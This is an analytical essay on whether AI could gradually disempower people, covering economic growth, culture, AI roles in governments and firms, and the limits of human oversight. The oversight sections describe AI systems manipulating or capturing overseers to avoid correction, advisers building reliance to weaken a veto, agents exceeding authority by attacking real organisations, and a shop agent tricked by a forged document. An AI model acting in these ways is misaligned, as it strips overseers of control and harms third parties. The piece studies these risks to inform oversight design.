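The starting shares matter less than the difference in growth rates. If AI systems began with only 1% of the assets and growth rates were unchanged, AI-run assets would still overtake those run by people after 71 years. But if both kinds of asset grew equally fast, people would keep their 80%. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run assets to grow faster because a company that insists on human approval will be slower than one that doesn't.

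### Can people live off their capital?

Tom Davidson doubts that the gap is inevitable. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people will stop earning wages. But some people will still own capital, and they can tell AI systems to make as much money with it as possible, without supervising the work. Their assets then also grow at 12%. Competition gives firms a reason to let AI systems make decisions, but not to let them keep the profits.

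Davidson expects that even if AI systems did earn wages, competition could drive those wages down. Anyone can start another copy of a system as long as its work pays for the computing power, so wages should fall towards the cost of that computing power and leave the systems little to save. If the systems earned more than this, people could tax the income at over 50% and share out the money. In the example, if people received half of the yearly growth of the AI-run assets, the human share would rise slowly from 80% towards 86%. If they received only a quarter, their share would settle at about 43%.

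Davidson's objection is stronger for wealth than for control. If AI systems invest people's money without supervision, those people still own it but don't direct it. Christiano's deceived investors also owned their shares. Davidson thinks handing over decisions could be an improvement if the systems are well aligned, but that is a separate question from whether people keep control.

Kulveit replied beneath the post that property and taxes both rely on a state to enforce them. Davidson answered that they already do. Another commenter pointed out that someone who loses her savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. If everyone lived off capital or state payments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position. This point is hard to answer because it applies even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. A government that no longer needs people's work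 would also have less reason to protect their property.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI systems process, and urges governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax would help, though a later government could still repeal it or keep the revenue.

Ordinary people may also be unable to buy the fastest-growing assets. One commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way, at the time, to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's related point that England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats held the slower-growing asset. But the entrepreneurs who overtook them were people, and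 rules that keep out small investors would also keep out most AI systems. Davidson concluded that such rules would concentrate wealth among the humans with access.

A better reason to expect a gap came up later in the exchange. An AI-run company could spend its revenue on whatever its software favours and record this as investment, much as a business owner might put a holiday through the company's books. Tax authorities would struggle to distinguish this spending from real investment, and the AI systems would not need to earn wages. Davidson agreed that this could shift the economy towards AI systems' preferences. It would still only happen if the companies' owners failed to notice or didn't mind.

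Kulveit also compared people's future position to that of the British monarch. The tax office still collects money in his name, but he can't spend it as he likes. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne. These events look more like seizures of power than a gradual loss of it.

On the economy, Davidson has the better case about humanity as a whole, because competition alone does not move wealth from humans to AI systems. But he acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would own significant capital, and he expects economic power to become highly concentrated among humans. His objection therefore gives everyone else little reason to expect to keep their influence. If developers solve alignment, he guesses that the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either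 extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

### Do consumers or producers shape what people want?

Davidson makes a similar case about culture. AI systems may write most songs and articles, but if people have most of the money, producers will have to make what people want. He accepts that some products will exploit psychological weaknesses, as some apps already do. But he expects people who get hooked to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who are doing well.

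Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. His example was political discussion on Twitter, where people with hardly any money in India and Pakistan run anonymous accounts that influence far richer Americans. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture and could therefore control it. But ownership seems a weak safeguard. Another commenter pointed out that humans already own the companies that produce clickbait, and those owners want readers' attention whether or not the articles do readers any good.

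*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives culture an even larger role than Kulveit and colleagues do, as the entry point for disempowerment, because people's values shape how they govern the economy and the state. It presents this as an established pattern, claiming that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But for this it cites a book chapter from 2014, which is too early to cover most of the effects of social media.

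Producing more content may not be enough to win people over. A commenter on Davidson's post wrote that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, even though his ideas threatened it, because the few writers on the aristocrats' side were much less witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, a group with 1% of the money might produce material almost as engaging as everyone else's, and readers could pick the side they liked. This assumes readers would see both sides, which depends on who runs the recommendation systems.

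Kulveit is right that money does not protect people from bad ideas, and Davidson's correction by example could be slow if the harm takes decades to show. But the evidence so far concerns humans influencing other humans. Tobacco advertising, for example, made people want something harmful for the benefit of tobacco companies' owners. Nobody has shown that culture would become harmful to people in general, including the owners, once AI systems produce most of it.

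### Would people let it happen?

People might stop the process when they saw where it was going. Davidson points out that a few countries and companies lead in AI, so only a small group would have to agree to stop it. Their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it, and suggests leaving most of the work until the problem starts to appear.

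One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A person could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system have full control of what is left. Each person who takes such a deal puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate might not agree on how to divide the benefits.

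Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. To compete, people have to use AI systems that give them a little value and divert more than 99% of what they produce to worthless projects. People come to believe that this is fine, because the belief justifies what they are already doing, and companies stop offering truthful AI systems that make them look bad. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He noted that radical cultural changes often happen as an older generation dies off, but people in this future may live much longer.

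The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. He writes that the feedback in their account always makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless might strike, riot or elect a government that bans it, long before AI can replace them.

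It is fair to criticise the account as too smooth, but less fair to suggest that Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance. They discuss strikes, protests and revolutions, and argue that AI would weaken all of them. Both sides could be right at different times, since a general strike would be very effective while most work still needs people but almost useless once it doesn't. That makes Davidson's advice to wait risky, because by the time the problem is obvious, people may have lost much of the bargaining power needed to fix it.

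## Which economic and political roles do AI systems hold now?

Handing a decision to an AI system can mean very different things. In the procurement office, an official might ask the system which bids look suspicious and then judge them herself, or she might never look at the bids at all. A scale with five steps makes real cases easier to compare:

1. The system advises, and a person decides.
2. The system drafts, for example by writing a contract that an official then edits.
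3. The system decides, but the decision takes effect only once a person approves it.
4. The system decides alone.
5. The system holds assets or an office in its own name.

Holding an office is different from making decisions, since a system could have a title and decide nothing. The scale is also based on what people formally do, so a director who signs every award without reading it still counts as approving it.

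The evidence is uneven too. Outsiders have confirmed some cases, others rest on an organisation's own account, and a few exist only as announcements.

### Advice to individuals

The best data on AI advice come from private life. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked at how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

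One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three risks. On a test set, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a fairly loose test, because two ratings picked at random from the four levels would be that close about 63% of the time.

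Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, in which Claude might confirm a user's delusion or make up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. With moderate cases included, the rate rose to about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% for health. It stayed below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

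In one pattern, people asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the text almost unchanged and immediately asked for the next message. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs that people had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both are probably undercounts, since few people return to a chat to report that its advice went wrong.

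Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits Oberman's model, in which an adviser rewarded for approval builds up reliance, but the study covered single conversations, so it could not show reliance growing. Among conversations users submitted as feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

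None of this measures what happens to institutions, and the study is a poor guide to them because of how it defines disempowerment. The definition excludes a lost skill, such as navigating by the stars once someone has GPS, if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values. Oberman's driver, who can't find the way without directions, would therefore not count as disempowered. But a ministry in the same position would have lost a lot, because officials who can no longer do a job can't easily check whether a machine is doing it well. The low rate for software is not too reassuring either, since a programmer can hand over nearly all of her work without one conversation that looks worrying.

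### Drafting laws and rulings

In 2023 a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a law that would stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged and did not tell his colleagues where it came from. They passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only once it was in force. The council kept all its formal power, since any member could have voted no or proposed a change. But the other councillors did not know they had a reason to read this bill differently from one a colleague had thought through.

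The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. It forecast that this would make law-making 70% faster.

Albania must bring its laws into line with EU law before it can join the European Union, and its prime minister, Edi Rama, says AI is already helping it do this much faster than Croatia did. Croatia needed seven years and an army of translators, drafters and lawyers, he told a forum in Paris in November 2026, according to Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. He gave no figures to support his claim about Albania's speed. The task is also easier than most law-making because, as he pointed out, the EU sets the rules.

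Judges use AI systems for smaller tasks. In 2025 the British tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed in a ruling that he had used one to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He wrote that he had checked the summaries, had not used AI for legal research and had made the decision himself. Because he disclosed this, the losing side can challenge his use of AI, which the residents of Porto Alegre could not do. *Who's in Charge?* mentions in passing that members of the UK's House of Commons also appear to use AI to write speeches.

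### Decisions that a person approves

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began a trial in six states in January 2026. In the trial, private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments qualify for payment before patients receive them. Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any final refusal. But the clinicians work for the companies, and the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. The requirement therefore gives people some control over the software but does little to protect patients' interests.

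Private arbitration has gone further than the courts in using AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases decided on documents alone. The system weighs the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing the final version. Both sides must agree to use the system. The value of the human review depends on how often arbitrators change the result, so that rate is worth tracking as cases build up.

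In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic grades this work as AL4, meaning that Claude takes the lead and people supervise. Supervision is looser than approval, since a supervisor may examine only part of what Claude does.

The rise is steep, but Anthropic produced the figure itself and used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledges. The result may also depend on how the company divides research into pieces. The figure measures who does the work, which is closer to dependence on AI than to control by AI. Anthropic's managers could keep choosing every research goal while needing far fewer researchers to reach it.

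### Decisions that nobody approves

Machines were making decisions without human involvement before the current AI systems existed. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments without any official's involvement, and a bank's fraud software can block a card without staff approval. The tax software follows rules that people wrote, so a taxpayer can find the rule and dispute it. The fraud software may have learned its own patterns, but its decisions are minor and a phone call can usually reverse them.

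Companies are now giving AI agents longer tasks. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax hardly changed. Managers reported these figures themselves, and a firm that is "scaling" agents might still require approval for everything the agents do. The lack of change in reported earnings effects is mildly reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because the argument for it depends on firms that delegate to AI outcompeting those that don't. However, profits may just take longer to respond.

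In a few experiments, an AI system has run an entire business, though a very small one. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the results in *Project Vend* (2025). The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people filled the fridge. It did not accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to pay into an account it had invented. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800.

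Anthropic tried again later that year with newer models, better tools for tracking costs and a second AI system as the shop's chief executive. Most of the losses stopped. Anthropic credited the tools and stricter procedures more than the AI chief executive, which often approved generous deals. A similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal* did much worse, losing more than $1,000. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation, and used a forged document to convince it that the board had suspended the AI chief executive.

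All of these were 2025 models, so the losses are a poor guide to what current ones would earn. The way they lost money matters more for public institutions. Much of the damage came from customers who wanted something and kept asking, and companies bidding for a government contract would have far more reason to do the same. (Agents have also exceeded the authority that people gave them, but a system that breaks its limits does not thereby hold a role.)

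### Seats and titles

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had become a voting member of its board. SKAI has one vote among several, so it can decide a matter only when the human members are split. The fund trained the system on internal documents and past board decisions, so its votes may tend to repeat those decisions and mostly strengthen whatever view already prevailed. SKAI could still have more influence than its one vote gives it if the other members hesitate to contradict it.

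Nominally, Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system political office. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that his new cabinet would include an AI system called Diella. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report from that month, reports him saying that Diella would manage and award all public tenders. He promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025).

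Diella had already worked since January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it helped people and businesses obtain official documents. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, a news agency report from Diella's first anniversary, notes that as a minister it has no building, staff or budget of its own. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

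Opposition members of parliament banged on their desks and shouted over Diella's appointment as minister, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes. Parliament approved the cabinet on 18 September. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

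So far there seem to be no such decisions in procurement. In September 2026, a year after Diella was made minister for tenders, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found that its role in them was still unclear, according to El País (Uruguay). The head of Albania's procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and that her colleagues had only just finished writing its technical specifications.

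### The investigation into Diella's makers

AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, is the subject of a corruption case. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors took action against eight people, and the agency's director and deputy director were put under house arrest (Tirana Times, 2025). The prosecutors suspect the two officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

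These are allegations. As of August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had indicted nobody. The public evidence doesn't support the further claim in Sula (2026), *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, that Diella itself is a smokescreen for embezzlement. According to IntelliNews, the contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used the platform for wrongdoing.

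The case still damages the argument for an AI minister. In a recorded speech that the government played to parliament, the avatar said it had no personal ambitions or interests, and elsewhere it said it had no relatives to favour. Even if this is true, AKSHI's managers do have relatives, and whoever runs the system can change what it does. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, made a similar point in El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026), warning that if the institutions that use AI lack integrity, it could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

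### What the government now plans

Rama's descriptions of Diella's powers are hard to reconcile. He first said the system would award every tender. El País also quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only fast data processing to it, not final decisions. In Paris in November 2026, he said he hoped AI would carry out the entire procurement process. Later that month in Tirana, he presented a new model of centralised procurement in which humans will still make the decisions, according to the government's summary.

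That summary, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, gives the most detailed account of the plan. Diella would assemble each company's file from more than 40 public registers, so bidders would no longer have to collect documents themselves. It would also oversee how officials write technical specifications, set price ceilings and evaluate offers. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported on 17 November that a second assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

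Even if people sign every award, a system that oversees the specifications and the scoring could strongly influence who wins. At the same event, Rama said that anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. This promise may be more useful than having people sign the awards, because a losing bidder has a stronger motive to find errors than an official with a stack of awards to sign. The check will work only if the file gives the reasons for each offer's score.

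The start date is also unsettled. In 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of autumn 2027 for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. On 7 October an Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, reported her saying that its use would begin "within autumn", which seems to mean 2026. The later date is much more believable, because Rama said in November that the government was only then ready to start building the new electronic system.

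Albania's procurement may have improved without Diella. Rama claims that purchases negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If the figures are right, people achieved this through ordinary reforms, since Diella was not yet handling tenders.

### Which steps of the scale are occupied

| Role of the AI system | Cases | State of the evidence |
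|---|---|---|
| Advises | Private conversations with Claude | Measured, partly by Anthropic's own staff |
| Drafts | Porto Alegre's law; a British tax ruling; EU law in Albania; laws in the United Arab Emirates | First two confirmed by the people involved; Albania self-reported; Emirates announced |
| Decides with approval or supervision | Medicare trial; construction arbitration; Anthropic's research | Operators' own accounts |
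| Decides alone | German tax assessments; card fraud; experimental shops | Established practice, except the shops, which were trials |
| Holds office | SKAI; Diella | Titles real; Diella's power over tenders only announced |
| Holds assets in its own name | None of these cases | Empty |

AI systems occupy the lower steps, and companies are moving them up the scale faster than governments are. Most decisions that machines make alone have low stakes or follow rules that people wrote. None of these governments lets an AI system award a contract, pass a law or settle a court case with no person able to stop it. Diella has the highest title of any system in the table, but its confirmed work is that of a chatbot. No AI system occupies the ownership step, and the Claude model that ran the shop was spending Anthropic's money.

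## Can human oversight keep AI-driven institutions answerable to people?

Human oversight means that a person approves an AI system's decisions or can at least stop them. It is the usual answer to the worry that people will lose control of institutions, but it only works if the overseer can find mistakes and has some motive to correct them.

### What an overseer needs

Suppose an official in the procurement office has to approve the system's choice of bus supplier. She needs information, such as the losing bids and the reasons for each score. She needs enough competence to notice that the winning price is unrealistically low, and enough time to look. She also needs the authority to refuse the award and an incentive to use it. The incentive is easy to overlook, and here it favours approval, because she can say she followed the system if the award turns out to be bad, but people will blame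 her for the delay if she blocks a good one.

If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. For example, the clinicians in the Medicare trial can overrule the software, but their employers profit from refusals.

An overseer also sees only the cases that reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that appointing competent reviewers is therefore not enough. For example, an office might save time by sending a reviewer only the awards that the system marks as uncertain. She would then never see an award that the system was confident about but got wrong. It is unclear how often this happens, since the paper's experiment covered one model and one task and did not observe reviewers at work.

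### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act tries to secure most of these conditions for "high-risk" systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that this category includes systems for some uses in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

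The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover information, competence and authority, but they cover time only if "support" includes it. Neither article gives overseers a reason to object or states what share of errors they should catch. Regulators could use a simple checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but they would need a much more expensive trial to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

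Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and countries' delays in setting up enforcement authorities.

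Some systems have even longer to comply. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that adopts an existing system in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before Article 14 applies. The amendment also weakened a general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but now they only have to support staff in learning about it, without having to guarantee any level of knowledge.

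### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The law assumes that suitable people with the right tools will notice when a system is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that relied on this assumption. Some restricted only fully automated decisions, so an office could comply by having someone click "approve". Others left the final decision to a person or called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

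Green concluded that most of the research showed people failing at oversight. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output to people did not reliably help, and sometimes it made them trust wrong answers more.

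Later reviews are less bleak. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, includes a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently because they made good use of information it lacked. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The other four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

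A recent experiment also suggests that the reviewer's skill matters. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The cadets had ten seconds or less to compare the shapes of the wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

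On the easier images, where a careful person could work out the right answer, members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. All the trials counted include those in which the AI was right, so the rates when its advice was wrong must be higher. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

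Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who would have scored 50% by guessing. It is reasonable for people to take a machine's advice when their own answers are little better than guesses. This is a problem for an institution that lets its experts go and leaves the checking to people who could not do the work themselves.

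Even useful advice can make people less independent. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of debt cases in which the person sued had not responded. AI help raised their accuracy from 78% to nearly 90% on one of the hardest checks, whether the debt was too old to sue over, but it helped less on most of the others. When the AI was wrong, reviewers who saw its recommendation tended to do slightly worse than those who worked without it. A court would probably accept that small loss for the sake of the overall gain.

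People may supervise AI systems less well as the systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong for experts with time and a stake in the result, but it may well be right about an official who has watched a system get the last thousand cases right.

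### How many cases people can check

Time is the easiest of the conditions to calculate. Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, and a proper review takes ten minutes. A full-time reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year, so reviewing everything takes

1,000,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ÷ 1,600 ≈ 104 reviewers.

A large agency could afford about 104 reviewers. But if AI makes decisions so cheap that the agency makes a hundred times as many, it will need about 10,400, and much of the saving from automation will disappear.

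Each reviewer reads 9,600 cases a year. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, she sees about 96 errors a year, enough to keep her alert. If one in 100,000 is wrong, she sees an error about once a decade, and may have stopped looking for them by the time one appears.

The agency could instead check a random sample. A sample of 1,000 cases takes one reviewer about a tenth of a year and measures a 1% error rate well. It should contain about ten errors, and will usually contain between four and sixteen. But the chance that it contains even one error of a kind that occurs once in 100,000 cases is

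1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

An error that gives about ten people a year the wrong decision is tolerable for parking fines but not for deportations. To have a 95% chance of finding such an error, the agency would have to sample about 300,000 cases, which would occupy 31 reviewers.

### Why a system might have reason to avoid correction

These calculations assume that the system has no reason to resist being checked. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a more capable system might have one. If an AI system chooses whatever actions best advance some goal, and people can overrule it, there is a chance that they will stop it before it reaches that goal. Reducing that chance improves the expected result, whatever the goal is.

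Suppose the result is worth 100 if people leave the system alone and nothing if they stop it, and there is a 5% chance they stop it. The expected result is 95. An action that cuts the chance to 1% raises the expected result to 99, so the system has reason to take any such action whose drawbacks amount to less than 4. The action need not harm anyone. For example, the system could make itself indispensable or influence the people who hold the veto.

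Clark's more original claim is that a benevolent goal does not remove this incentive. If a system aims at the welfare of a city's million residents and only ten officials can overrule it, capturing those officials would lower the city's total welfare by only 0.001%, even if it ruined their lives. On Clark's simplest assumptions, this loss deters the system only if the share of residents who hold the veto is at least as large as the share of the goal that the system would recover by capturing them. If capturing them would recover 4% of the goal, at least 40,000 residents would have to hold the veto. That would be a good argument for giving many people some power to overrule AI systems, instead of leaving it to a small expert board.

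The argument depends on strong assumptions. It adds up welfare across people and counts only the harm to the captured officials. Most importantly, it assumes a system that treats its goal as settled, and so learns nothing from being overruled about what people want or about its own mistakes. A system that is unsure of its goal could learn from correction and would then have reason to preserve it. Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled systems are, and that the argument shows that an incentive exists but not how strong it is. The argument also doesn't apply to software that merely scores bids by a fixed formula.

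### How advice weakens a veto

Oberman's model of an AI adviser makes a weaker assumption, that the adviser is rewarded for approval. Oberman measures a person's power by the best result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says. Suppose a reviewer's own judgement yields a result worth 1 in each case, and the worst possible advice yields 0. If she follows the advice four-fifths of the time, she can guarantee an average of only 0.2. Her actual results may be excellent, but only while the advice stays good.

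This kind of influence is hard to test for. Advice can build reliance even when it recommends what the reviewer would have done without it, so an inspector checking each message would find nothing wrong. A single test before the system goes into use would also miss the reliance, because it develops later. Oberman proves that when an outside limit is placed on influence, the reviewer can lose only a limited part of her guarantee. An office could set such a limit by having reviewers decide some cases without the system. Erasing the memory of the interaction often enough removes the adviser's incentive to build reliance, but neither measure reverses losses that bad advice has already caused.

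The proofs assume that a reviewer who does not follow the advice acts as if she had never heard it. Real people often use advice to form their own plan, as when a driver sees a suggested detour, guesses there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. The model may therefore overstate the loss. But it also understates the loss by assuming that her own judgement stays just as good no matter how rarely she uses it.

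### Agents that exceeded their authority

In the summer of 2026, some AI systems went beyond what people had authorised. In July, agents in an OpenAI security test attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, far more than anyone could have read as they appeared. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Those tests went back to April.

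In both cases the overseers' main problem was a lack of information. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic took months to report what had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the world's most expert users of AI, so an ordinary ministry could hardly expect to do better.

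Once people at OpenAI knew, they used their authority to contain the agents and pause part of the company's training for two weeks. In September the company shelved the planned release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that people can no longer stop AI systems. They are also weak evidence for Clark's argument, since METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to escape human control. They do show that systems can exceed their authority without a settled plan to do so.

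### Checking without reading everything

Democracies have always checked only some official decisions. An appeal court hears only the cases that someone brings, auditors sample the accounts, and voters judge a government every few years, mostly on results they can see. Partial checking is often enough, because officials who cheat risk exposure and the people they harm have a reason to complain.

Green similarly proposes requiring an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, rather than relying on an official to correct each decision. The justification would have to include evidence that any planned human review works, and the agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case. People would then make the decision when they have the most time and information, though Oberman's result is a reason to repeat the review after reliance has had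 time to grow.

AI could also greatly reduce the work of checking decisions. Suppose a second system reads all one million decisions and flags 90% of the wrong ones, along with 1% of the correct ones. If ten decisions are wrong, it flags nine of them and about 10,000 correct ones. One full-time reviewer could read everything it flags, whereas reading every decision would take 104 reviewers. Only about one flagged case in 1,100 would be a real error, so the agency would have to insert some known errors to find out whether the reviewer was still paying attention.

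The second system is useful only if it misses different errors from the first. Two systems built on the same model may miss the same errors, so the second might flag none of the ten. The agency can find this out only by testing both on cases that people have worked out for themselves, so it still needs some people who can do the job unaided.

Someone outside the agency should also choose which cases to examine. If the system under review could influence the selection, Clark's incentive would apply to the audit as well as the veto. The auditors would also need records they can compare with what happened. Article 26 of the European Commission's text requires organisations to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a harm that takes years to appear.

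The threat of exposure deters a dishonest clerk but not software, so the consequences have to fall on a person who can change or withdraw the system. Managers have little reason to fix software if they can blame someone else for its mistakes, and Green warns that oversight rules tend to move blame from the managers who chose an algorithm to the junior staff who operate it.

Finally, the institution has to be able to manage without the system for a while. A benefits office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't switch off a faulty system without stopping people's payments, so its director will be tempted to leave the software running. Keeping enough trained staff to take over would solve this, but they cost money every year, including the years when nothing goes wrong. An institution under competitive pressure will be inclined to cut them first.

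## Would it be enough for each AI system to do what its principal wants?

Officials would have much less to check if every AI system reliably did what its principal wanted. But the effect on an institution would depend on who the principal was. It could be the person typing the instructions, the firm paying for the system, the company that trained it or the government. Some developers hope to build systems that serve humanity as a whole, but there is nobody to give instructions on humanity's behalf.

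### Three ways to align one ministry

Suppose a housing ministry uses an AI system to divide a building fund among towns. Before an election, the minister tells the system to favour towns where her party might lose. A system aligned with the minister would move the money to those towns and draft a plausible justification.

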